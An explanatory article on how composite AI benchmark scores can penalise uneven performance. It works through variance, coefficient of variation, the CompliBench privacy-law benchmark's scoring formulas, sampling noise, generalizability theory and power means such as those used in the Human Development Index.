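# Stability-aware composite scores for AI benchmarks

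## Why an average can hide an unreliable model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Most benchmarks yield several results per model, since researchers can mark the same answers in more than one way and test the model in more than one setting. A composite score combines several such results into one number, so readers can rank models in a single list. The simplest composite is the average, but in an average, high results offset low ones. A stability-aware composite score is meant to correct this by lowering the score of a model that does well in some settings and badly in others.

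Suppose a tester measures the accuracy of two invented models under three conditions. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. It is a base metric, meaning a measure of performance before scores are combined. A condition is a setting of the test, such as the wording of the prompt or the country whose law the model must apply. The even model scores 0.6 under all three conditions, while the uneven model scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. Both average 0.6, so a leaderboard of averages would rank them equally.

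If the three conditions come up equally often and each answer stands alone, the two models are equally useful, since each gets about 60 questions in 100 right. If half of the questions fall under the third condition and a quarter under each of the others, the uneven model drops to 0.5 while the even one stays at 0.6. The gap is wider for a job that needs a correct answer under all three conditions in turn. If errors are independent, the even model completes 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 of such jobs and the uneven model 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.126, which is 42% lower, compared with 17% lower in the previous case. A user who only works under the first condition should choose the uneven model, which scores 0.9 there.

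How the conditions differ also matters. If only the phrasing of the question changes, the drop from 0.9 to 0.2 is brittleness, meaning a large loss of performance after a change that should matter little.

### Measuring the spread

The average, or mean, is the sum of the results divided by their number. Each result's deviation is the result minus the mean. For the uneven model, the deviations are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4. Their squares are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.16, and the mean of the squares, 0.26 / 3 = 0.087, is the variance. The square root of the variance, 0.294, is the standard deviation, which is on the same scale as accuracy. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean, here 0.294 / 0.6 = 0.49. For the even model, all three measures of spread are zero.

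Variance and CV can give different answers about which model is steadier. The table adds a third invented model whose results are exactly half those of the uneven one.

| Model | Results | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uneven | 0.90, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.087 | 0.294 | 0.49 |
| Uneven, halved | 0.45, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.022 | 0.147 | 0.49 |

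Variance depends on the absolute size of the gaps between a model's results, while the CV depends on their size relative to the model's mean. Halving every result therefore cuts the variance to a quarter but leaves the CV unchanged. When the mean is near zero, the CV can be high even if the gaps are small. A model that scores 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06 is consistently poor, yet its CV is 0.72, well above that of the uneven model.

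A stability penalty uses such a measure of spread to lower a model's composite score. The crudest version subtracts the standard deviation from the mean, which leaves the even model's score at 0.6 and lowers the uneven model's to about 0.31.

### A composite without a stability penalty

Combining benchmarks is common practice, and most readers of AI news in 2026 will have met at least one composite. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a product of the research organisation Epoch AI, draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It is not a plain average. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index relies on item response theory, a technique from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each AI model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is

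1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))),

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50% on it, and the slope sets how fast the expected score climbs from there. Epoch AI estimates all these quantities together from the available results, then fixes the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The equation has no term for unevenness. A surprisingly bad result on one benchmark may lower the capability estimate somewhat, and the fit treats the rest of the gap as noise. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows what the overall figure can conceal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. A programmer who chose by the overall index would have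 picked the model with the lower software engineering score. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that capturing capability in a single number is "over-simplified".

### CompliBench

*Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (Zhang, Ran and Tang, 2025) introduces CompliBench, a benchmark that tests whether language models can recognise breaches of privacy law in the source code of Android apps. Its composite scores include penalties for instability. The paper's formulas and result tables are detailed enough for readers to check much of the arithmetic.

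The code comes from public Android projects. The laws are Brazil's LGPD, Singapore's PDPA and Canada's PIPEDA. Each model is scored under several conditions, one of which is the jurisdiction, meaning the country whose law applies. To make the answer key, an AI system proposed articles of law that each piece of code might breach. Human annotators then confirmed, corrected or rejected the proposals, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

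In Task 1, the model receives a location in the code and must rank the legal articles that apply to it. The location can be a whole file, a module (usually the main class or component inside a file), or a line or short span. Zhang and colleagues call this level of detail the granularity. In Task 2, the model receives a short snippet and must name every article the snippet implicates. Task 1 scores the ranking of article identifiers for a location that the prompt supplies, so a good result is weak evidence that a model could find the offending line in a repository by itself. The paper nevertheless often describes Task 1 as a search for suspicious code, and its formal definition has the model ranking pieces of code.

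| Law | Files | Modules | Lines | Snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGPD (Brazil) | 90 | 90 | 208 | 208 |
| PDPA (Singapore) | 77 | 78 | 239 | 239 |
| PIPEDA (Canada) | 124 | 124 | 393 | 393 |

Two features of the data affect any measure of stability. The file and module counts are almost identical because most files contribute one main component, so two of the three levels cover nearly the same code. The mix of projects also varies by law. The project Dash supplies 419 of the 1,404 raw instances that Zhang and colleagues list by repository, and AIRAVAT appears only under the Canadian law. A model's results can therefore differ between jurisdictions partly because the code differs.

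Each task has six base metrics, and their scores for a single answer can differ widely. For example, if two Brazilian articles, 7 and 46, apply to a file and a model ranks its guesses as 5, 7, 12, 46, 6, the Task 1 metrics are as follows.

| Metric | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Acc@1 | Share of the correct articles found in first place | 0 |
| Acc@5 | Share of the correct articles found in the top five | 1 |
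| R-precision | Share of correct articles in the top two, since two apply | 0.5 |
| MRR | One divided by the rank of the first correct article | 0.5 |
| MAP | Mean precision at the ranks of the correct articles | 0.5 |
| nDCG@5 | Credit for correct articles in the top five, discounted by rank | 0.65 |

The same ranking can score anywhere from zero to full marks. Acc@1 also has a low maximum because only one article can be ranked first, so when two articles apply, even a perfect ranking scores only 0.5.

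Task 2 starts from the F1 score, which balances the articles a model wrongly names against those it misses. Micro-F1 pools all articles together, macro-F1 gives each article equal weight, and weighted-F1 weights them by frequency. The choice makes a large difference in this dataset because section 4.3 of the Canadian law, on consent, appears 166 times among the labels and section 4.6 only four times, yet both count the same in macro-F1. The Jaccard index divides the number of correctly named articles by the number that are either named or correct. Normalised coverage error measures how far down the model's list a reader must go to find all the correct articles. Hamming loss is the share of yes-or-no decisions, one per article, that the model gets wrong. A low loss is easy to get when few articles apply. If two of twenty possible articles apply, a model that names none makes only two errors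 in twenty, a loss of 0.1, but its F1 score is zero.

Zhang and colleagues object more broadly to single metrics because each describes only one slice of the results. A model may have a high MAP for whole files but a very low one for lines, do well under one country's law but less well under another, or label snippets well while failing Task 1. A reader given a page of separate metrics has to spot these inconsistencies unaided. Zhang and colleagues argue that an auditor needs a model that performs reliably at every level of detail and under every law that applies.

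The CompliBench tables cover six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The versions tested date from 2024 and 2025, and all have been superseded. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates of 28 October 2025 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 February 2026 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o in its API on 14 January 2027. The tables are still useful for studying how the formulas behave, but they don't measure what current models can do.

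### From 72 results to one number

For each model, CompliBench produces 54 base results in Task 1 (six metrics, three levels, three laws) and 18 in Task 2 (six metrics, three laws). Four composite scores reduce these to a single figure.

| Score | What it combines | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| SGS | One Task 1 metric across file, module and line | Six values per law |
| RCS | Six SGS values for Task 1, or six base metrics for Task 2 | One value per task and law |
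| CRGS | The three RCS values of one task, across the laws | One value per task |
| OCS | The two tasks within each law, then the three laws | One value per model |

The first step is to calculate SGS, an average that is pulled towards the weakest level's score, minus a deduction for the spread between levels. Task 2 has no levels, so this step does not apply to it.

RCS then combines six metrics into one score for a given task and law. Several of the metrics, such as MRR and MAP, tend to rise and fall together, so a plain average would in effect count the same strength twice. RCS instead uses a ranking method called TOPSIS, which scores a model by how close its results are to perfect and how far they are from all zeros. It measures both with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the overlap between metrics.

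CRGS combines the results for the three laws, again with a deduction for spread. OCS is built from RCS rather than from the two CRGS values. It pairs Task 1 with Task 2 within each law, deducts for any gap between them, and then combines the three laws with a further deduction for spread.

For Task 1 under the Brazilian law, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has six SGS values, from 0.1314 for Acc@1 to 0.5520 for MRR, which combine into an RCS of 0.3270. Its RCS is 0.3100 under the Singaporean law and 0.3998 under the Canadian law, and its CRGS for the task is 0.3425. For Task 2, the three RCS values are 0.3932, 0.3811 and 0.4320, and the CRGS is 0.4011. Its OCS is 0.3295, the highest of the six models. Some passages in the paper rank GPT-4o first overall, one of them with an OCS of 0.541, but the results table ranks it third at 0.2736.

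The variance of 0.087 for the uneven model above comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of results. Many statistics programs divide by one less than that number, which would give 0.13. Zhang and colleagues do not state their divisor, but their Task 1 CRGS for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.3054, follows from their formula when the divisor is three. A divisor of two would give 0.3039.

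Two real models in the tables, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1, show the same pattern as the two invented ones. Gemini's six RCS values average 0.233, and o1's average 0.214. Gemini has the higher RCS in four of the six cases, including all three laws in Task 2. In Task 1, however, it falls to 0.0342 under the Brazilian law and 0.0396 under the Singaporean one, where o1 has 0.0830 and 0.0468. o1 has the higher OCS, at 0.0686 compared with 0.0538 for Gemini, which drops to last place. The other four models are in the same order under both measures.

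## Which kinds of variation count against a model

Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro should rank below o1 in CompliBench's overall score depends on why its results are uneven. Results can vary across repeated runs of the same question, wordings of the same request, granularities, jurisdictions and metrics.

This variation alone is poor evidence of a fault if a competent system that makes some mistakes would vary too. Comparing the model with a perfect system is a less useful test, because a system with full marks everywhere has almost no room to vary.

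| Variation between | Perfect system | Competent but imperfect system |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | None | Little, if the question has one right answer |
| Wordings | None | Little, if the meaning stays the same |
| Granularities | None, if every level has the same maximum score | Some, because a line can be harder to judge than a file |
| Jurisdictions | None, if every law has the same maximum score | Some, because laws and test items differ in difficulty |
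| Metrics | Some, because some metrics have a maximum below 1 | Some |

Which variation should count against a model also depends on its intended use. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability means little without a definition of failure and a description of the operating conditions. For example, a firm that sells its app only in Singapore has no reason to mark a model down for a weak result in Canada.

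### Repeated runs

Most language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the output is. Even at a temperature of zero, rounding in the hardware and the load on a shared server can change an answer.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in AI agents, models that act through tools such as a web browser or a booking system. They divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics in total.

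| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs agree? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does accuracy survive a disturbance? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence match its success? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often and how badly does the agent break rules? | Compliance, harm severity |

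Their overall score averages the first three dimensions. They report safety separately, because an average could conceal a rare catastrophe.

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The original τ-bench set had 50 airline tasks, but 24 contained errors. Each agent ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it.

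Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of attempts. The first always solves the same 60 tasks in 100 and fails the other 40, so its chance of success p on any task is either 1 or 0, and its outcome consistency is 1. The second has a 60% chance on every task, and its outcome consistency is 0.2² = 0.04. The first agent is easier to work with because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

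An agent that always fails also scores 1 on outcome consistency, because p = 0 gives (−1)² = 1. If it reports zero confidence every time, it gets a perfect Brier score as well. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made their metrics independent of accuracy, so outcome consistency is only informative alongside an accuracy figure. On GAIA, some models were more consistent on the harder tasks, probably because they failed them every time.

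Five runs also overestimate consistency on average. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a true consistency of 0, but five runs can't split evenly between success and failure. The possible scores for a task are 0.04, 0.36 and 1, and they average 0.2 for this agent. In general, using K runs adds 4p(1 − p)/K to the expected score for a task with success probability p. Anyone who copies the formula from an earlier preprint also risks copying a mistake in the calculation, which Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for finding.

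Outcome consistency was low across the 15 models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with 100% accuracy would automatically be consistent, but current models are far from that accuracy on realistic tasks. They also accept that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but would not be very useful.

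Sometimes a model's answers vary because the question is flawed. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (Alam, 2026) describes Probity, a benchmark of 470 questions about real venture-financing filings. A typical question asks what share of a company an investor owns after a funding round. The person who wrote the answer key read the whole filing, but the models see only an extract. Alam asked each of 12 model configurations every question 20 times, at a temperature of 0.7, and counted a result as unstable unless all 20 answers agreed.

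Alam then checked whether each extract contained the evidence for its answer. Instability was 8.7% on the 427 questions that passed this check and 25.5% on the 36 that failed. Only 17 of those 36 lacked the evidence, so the difference does not isolate the effect of missing evidence.

| Questions | Number | Unstable results |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 427 | 8.7% |
| Evidence missing from the extract | 17 | 33.8% |
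| Numbers present, but the answer needs a calculation | 17 | 18.6% |
| Answer key not traceable to a document | 2 | 12.5% |

Alam tested the obvious explanation by using new extracts that contained the evidence, predicting beforehand that instability would drop below 16.1%. On the ten questions that allowed this repair, instability fell only from 26.7% to 20.8%, and the 95% interval for the change included zero. Ten questions are too few to rule out an effect, but Alam withdrew the causal claim. The questions that failed the check were also harder, with an accuracy of 72% compared with 91% for the others.

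When the extract lacks the evidence needed to answer a question, a wrong answer is more excusable than one that changes between runs. If the test accepts "the extract does not say" as a reply, a competent system could give it 20 times out of 20. Still, a benchmark that contains such questions will show more instability than a user with complete documents would see.

Requiring all 20 answers to agree is strict. If a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time, the chance of at least one different answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. With five runs it would be 23%, so rates from tests with different numbers of runs are not comparable. Alam's measure also ignores correctness. On the audited questions, the models gave 20 identical answers in 91.3% of cases but 20 correct ones in 86.0%, so about 5% of cases were stable but wrong.

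### Wordings of one request

Two requests with the same meaning should get the same answer, so the case for counting variation as brittleness is strongest when only the wording changes. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by dividing an agent's accuracy on reworded instructions by its accuracy on the originals, capping the ratio at 1. Most recent models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well, which makes the drops from ordinary rewording more surprising.

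A ratio of totals can be perfect even when every result changes. This would happen if an agent solved only tasks 1 to 50 of a 100-task benchmark with the original wording and only tasks 51 to 100 with the new wording.

Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, avoid this by comparing answers prompt by prompt. They tested eleven models on 16 prompts from each of six datasets, most of them factual questions. They rewrote each prompt in many ways, by changing its politeness, adding typing noise or restructuring the sentence. For each rewrite they measured how far some property of the answer moved from its value for the original prompt, as a fraction of a fixed range. A prompt's instability is the root mean square of these shifts:

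√((shift₁² + shift₂² + … + shiftₙ²) / n).

The model's score is the average over prompts, and lower is better. Omar and colleagues abbreviate it SGS, but it is unrelated to CompliBench's SGS.

Unlike a standard deviation, this measure registers shifts that are all the same size. If an answer shifts by 0.2 under each of three rewrites, the standard deviation of the shifts is zero, but the root mean square is 0.2. Squaring also gives large shifts more weight, so shifts of 0, 0 and 0.6 score 0.35, even though they also average 0.2. Correctness does not affect this score either, so a model that repeats the same wrong answer under every wording gets zero, the best possible score.

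Omar and colleagues applied the measure to several properties, including the model's confidence and how closely it mirrors the user's style. Two others are scores for the answer's text: BLEU, which measures overlap in exact wording, and BERTScore, which is meant to capture similarity of meaning. Three commercial models rank differently under these two scores.

| Model | BLEU, all datasets | BLEU, Natural Questions only | BERTScore, all datasets |
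|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.414 | 0.354 | 0.056 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.312 | 0.373 | 0.105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.505 | 0.504 | 0.120 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is steadier than GPT-5.4 on BLEU overall, but the order reverses on the Natural Questions dataset. It also reverses when BERTScore replaces BLEU.

The evidence for the BERTScore reversal is much stronger than the evidence for the Natural Questions reversal. On Natural Questions, the gap of 0.019 rests on 16 prompts, and the standard deviation across prompt scores is 0.12 for GPT-5.4 and 0.32 for Gemini. Dividing these by the square root of the number of prompts gives standard errors (the typical sampling error of an average) of 0.03 and 0.08, so the gap could easily be chance. The BERTScore gap of 0.049 rests on 96 prompts with standard deviations of about 0.02, and it is more than ten times its standard error. Plausibly, GPT-5.4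 often expresses the same content in new words. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that BLEU may count harmless paraphrase as instability.

All of this assumes that the rewrites keep the meaning, which can easily fail in medicine. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) shows that software that compares sentences can rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as very similar, though a model ought to treat them differently. Alkaeed and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 38% of automatic rewrites changed the meaning, although their introduction gives 10% to 15% for the same study. For their own test, they generated ten rewrites of each of 200 medical questions. They kept a rewrite only if a language-inference model judged that the original and the rewrite implied each other, and they added a second AI judge and a clinician's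 audit.

Omar and colleagues used a weaker filter for changes in politeness and sentence structure, requiring a BERTScore above 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to preserve all the information, then removed outputs that were very short or had formatting errors. Some of the brittleness in both studies may therefore come from models responding correctly to a changed request.

### Granularities, laws and metrics

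A difference between a model's scores at different granularities is harder to count against it. Zhang and colleagues point out that an app may call similar functions in several places but break the law at only one of them, where a particular check is missing. A competent model could therefore identify the right file but the wrong line.

Acc@1 can widen the gap between line and file scores. If a line breaches one article and the file containing it breaches two, a perfect ranking scores 1 for the line but 0.5 for the file.

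Poor line-level results still matter to an auditor who has to get the code fixed. But a low line-level score already lowers the average, and a stability penalty lowers the composite again for the same shortfall. That second deduction needs its own justification, for instance that the job fails unless the model is right at every level.

Laws raise a similar problem. The LGPD, PDPA and PIPEDA divide their duties into articles differently, and the scope and exceptions of consent vary between them. Each also has articles that rarely apply, which a model can miss if it relies on the common ones. If one law is harder to apply than the others, even a competent system will score lower under it, and penalizing the gap penalizes the model for the law's difficulty. A company that must comply with all three may still want to know about the gap, whatever its cause.

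Variation between metrics is the weakest evidence against a model. The perfect ranking that scores 0.5 on Acc@1 for the file scores 1 on MRR, so its standard deviation is 0.25 even though it contains no mistakes. Differences between metrics are more useful for diagnosing a model's errors. For example, a high Acc@5 with a low MRR suggests that the model finds the relevant articles but ranks them too low.

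### How much spread chance produces

Even if three conditions are equally difficult, a finite test will give them different scores. The Singaporean part of CompliBench has 77 files. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 0.5 under three conditions, each with 77 independent items. The variance of each measured accuracy is

p(1 − p)/n = 0.25/77 = 0.00325,

and its square root is 0.057. About a third of such measurements will land outside the range from 0.44 to 0.56. The three scores will therefore spread out although the model is equally good everywhere, and a formula that penalises spread will deduct something for it.

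The expected deduction depends on the divisor used to calculate the variance of the three scores. A divisor of two gives an expected variance of 0.00325. CompliBench's published figures fit a divisor of three, which gives 0.00216, or a standard deviation of about 0.047.

To correct for chance, one subtracts the expected noise from the observed variance. Suppose the three measured accuracies are 0.58, 0.50 and 0.42.

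| Step | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, divisor three | 0.0043 | 0.065 |
| Expected from chance | 0.0021 | 0.046 |
| Remainder | 0.0021 | 0.046 |

The subtraction removes half of the variance. The remaining half is an estimate and doesn't prove a real difference, since equal true accuracies would produce a spread at least this large about one time in seven. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the usual practice is to record zero. Subtracting has little effect when the gaps are large. For the uneven model with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, it lowers the standard deviation only from 0.294 to 0.292.

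Some gaps in the published CompliBench results are small enough for this to matter. In Task 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's three RCS values have a standard deviation of 0.022. An accuracy of 0.4, measured on the same numbers of snippets, would have a standard deviation of about 0.025 from chance alone. This comparison is rough because RCS is not an accuracy. A proper estimate would need a bootstrap, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the test items.

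Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* how easily such noise can be mistaken for sensitivity to wording. They compared 20 prompts on three small open models, using five random samples of test questions. Only the sample changed, since the prompts and models stayed the same and the models always chose the most probable next word. With 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Mistral had a different best prompt in each of the five samples. A developer who had seen only one sample could have wrongly concluded that its best prompt was better worded than the rest.

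Du and colleagues also tried a remedy, which is to choose the prompt with the highest value of

mean − z × standard deviation / √K,

where K is the number of samples and z sets the strength of the deduction. This looks like a stability penalty but penalises uncertainty, so it shrinks as the tester collects more samples. A penalty for real brittleness should not shrink in that way. The remedy had mixed results. With z = 1, it beat the plain average in 6 of 18 comparisons, lost in 4 and tied in 8.

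Running each question more times removes only part of the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from random answers to a given question, from data noise, which comes from having only a sample of the possible questions. The variances of the two add up to the total variance. If a model has a 90% chance of success on half of all questions and a 10% chance on the rest, its accuracy is 0.5 and the total variance per question is 0.25, with 0.09 from prediction noise and 0.16 from data noise. Ten runs of each question cut the prediction noise to 0.009 but leave the data noise unchanged, so on 77 questions the standard error falls only from 0.057 to 0.047.

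Using the same questions under two conditions can reduce data noise, because a hard question lowers both scores and much of the error cancels in the difference. CompliBench is partly paired in this way, since its files and modules cover nearly the same code. The simple subtraction above assumes independent samples, so it would remove too much from a comparison between those two levels. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, for example, the expected noise in the spread is half as large as it would be with independent samples.

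Many of CompliBench's items come from one project, Dash, and pieces of code from the same app probably resemble each other. Clustered items like these carry less information than the same number of unrelated items, so the true standard error of each score is larger than the formula suggests.

### Separating a hard law from an unsteady model

After subtracting noise, we still need to know whether a real gap comes from the model or from the condition. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for exams and human raters, separates these sources by comparing several models under the same conditions and splitting the variance of the scores into one component for each source. The table shows four invented models under three laws.

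| Model | Law 1 | Law 2 | Law 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.082 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.082 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.082 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A penalty for spread would lower the scores of A, B and C equally and leave D's unchanged. But A, B and C all score 0.10 lower on each successive law, which suggests that the laws differ in difficulty.

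The calculation starts with three mean squares, which are sums of squared deviations divided by the number of independent deviations. They are 0.0200 for models, 0.0225 for laws and 0.0025 for the remainder, meaning whatever the average of the model and the average of the law fail to predict. The remainder also inflates the other two, so one subtracts it before dividing by the number of scores behind each average:

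- models: (0.0200 − 0.0025) / 3 = 0.0058
- laws: (0.0225 − 0.0025) / 4 = 0.0050
- remainder: 0.0025

The laws therefore account for twice as much variance as the remainder. Only the remainder can reflect instability specific to a model, and it combines sampling noise with real interactions between models and laws. If each score came from 77 independent items, chance would contribute a variance of about 0.0031, more than the whole remainder.

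However, the remainder can't simply replace the stability penalty, because it measures departures from the common pattern in either direction. D departs the most here, even though it does equally well under all three laws. A user who needs a model for all three might well prefer D to B, although both average 0.50.

The generalizability coefficient, calculated from the same components, measures how reliable a ranking is. It is the share of variance in the models' averages that comes from lasting differences between them. Here it is 0.0058 / (0.0058 + 0.0025/3) = 0.875, so a new set of similar laws would probably produce a similar ranking.

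Several recent studies apply this method to language models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined a safety benchmark in which three AI judges decide whether a response is acceptable. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's average, and disagreement between judges over particular items added 16.7%. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. On MMLU, which uses an answer key instead of judges, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and all prompt terms combined for 2.7%.

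These shares seem to conflict with other work that Messing cites, in which formatting alone moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. This may be partly because Messing required all prompt variants to keep the same task, answer format and scoring method. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) tested three families of prompting strategy and also reports little variance from prompts. The share can also be small even when results on individual questions change, if gains and losses cancel out.

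Messing's framework also explains why large tests can give false confidence. In simplified form, the variance of an average score is

item variance / items + prompt variance / prompts + interaction variance / (items × prompts).

Adding items shrinks the first and last terms but doesn't change the middle one. If prompt variance is 0.0004 and the tester uses a single prompt, an error of about 0.02 remains no matter how many items there are. In two applications, Messing found that conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

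Some studies use the method to test whether a result describes the model at all. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) calculates how much of a model's apparent ordering of outcomes changes with the measuring instrument. If that ratio is near one, the result describes the pairing of model and instrument rather than the model itself.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tests whether a model's safety ranking would hold if the benchmark or the scaffold, the software that surrounds the model, changed. With five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, the generalizability coefficient was 0.251. The interaction between models and benchmarks accounted for about 59% of the variance, so a model's relative safety depended heavily on the benchmark. Using eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise the coefficient to a projected 0.51. The estimate is very imprecise, with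 a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, because five models are a small sample from which to generalize. CompliBench, with six models and three laws, would have much the same problem.

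## Averages that give more weight to the weakest result

Subtracting a measure of spread is one way to mark down an uneven model. Another is to replace the arithmetic mean with an average that falls further when one result is low. The geometric mean of three results is the cube root of their product, and the harmonic mean is three divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For the uneven model, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, they are

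- geometric: (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.2)^(1/3) = 0.126^(1/3) = 0.501
- harmonic: 3 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.7 + 1/0.2) = 3 / 7.54 = 0.398

Both belong to a family called the power means, which share one formula:

((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

An exponent p of 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its value approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, the value approaches the lowest result. At p = −10, for example, the uneven model scores 0.223, while the even model scores 0.6 at any exponent. CompliBench's SGS and CRGS include means of this kind and a separate penalty for spread.

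The table shows the uneven model's score under four members of the family, and what happens when one of its results rises by 0.1.

| Mean | Exponent | Uneven model | First result rises to 1.0 | Third result rises to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.600 | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Geometric | 0 | 0.501 | 0.519 | 0.574 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.398 | 0.404 | 0.511 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.300 |

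The lower the exponent of a power mean, the more a model's score gains from improving its weakest result rather than its strongest. Improving a result never lowers a power mean, but it can lower the mean minus the standard deviation.

### Choosing the exponent

Compensation is the extent to which a good result can make up for a bad one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) calls p the "compensability exponent" because it determines how much a high result must rise to offset a small loss on a low one. The required gain is (high/low)^(1 − p) times the loss. For the uneven model's results of 0.9 and 0.2, this factor is 1 under the arithmetic mean, 4.5 under the geometric mean and about 20 under the harmonic mean. Under the minimum, no gain on the high result can offset the loss.

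The right exponent depends on how much a weak result harms the user. The arithmetic mean suits someone whose questions come equally from all three conditions, while the geometric mean suits a job that needs a correct answer under each condition. The uneven model completes 0.126 of such jobs, the same share as a model that scores 0.501 under all three.

The harmonic mean suits a user who can recognise a wrong answer and keeps asking until the model answers correctly. If the attempts are independent, the uneven model needs 1.1 attempts on average under the first condition, 1.4 under the second and 5 under the third. The average across the three is 2.5, the same as for a model with an accuracy of 0.398 under every condition. The minimum suits a user who has to plan for the worst condition, for instance because an opponent can choose it.

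In each case, the mean is the score of an even model that would serve the user equally well. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, applied this idea to incomes. The "equally distributed equivalent" is the income per head that, if everyone received it, would produce the same social welfare as the actual distribution. Atkinson's measure of inequality is the proportional gap between this figure and the arithmetic mean:

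A = 1 − equivalent / mean.

The equivalent depends on an inequality-aversion parameter, ε, and is the power mean with exponent p = 1 − ε. For the uneven model, A is 0.16 with the geometric mean (ε = 1) and 0.34 with the harmonic mean (ε = 2). Halving every result changes neither A nor the coefficient of variation.

According to *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021), the great value of this approach is that it makes value judgements explicit, since anyone who uses the measure has to state how much they dislike inequality by choosing ε. The drawback is that the results can depend heavily on ε, as the ranking of countries did when Atkinson applied the measure to international data. Fourati avoids picking one exponent by averaging the score over all exponents from −1 to 1, but the choice of that range is also a judgement.

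### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index (HDI) combines three indices for each country, covering health, education and income. Each index runs from 0 to 1. The HDI was the arithmetic mean of these indices before 2010 and has been their geometric mean since (Anand, 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*). The change dropped the assumption that the three were perfect substitutes.

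For many countries, the choice of mean has little effect on the score. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the example of Benin, whose indices are 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. Their geometric mean is 0.515, and their arithmetic mean is 0.525.

UNDP still lets a high score fully offset a low one inside the education index, which is the arithmetic mean of an index for adults' years of schooling and an index for children's expected years of schooling. It does so because many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are very eager to get all their children into school. A composite can therefore use different means at different steps, depending on which weaknesses its designers think a strength should offset.

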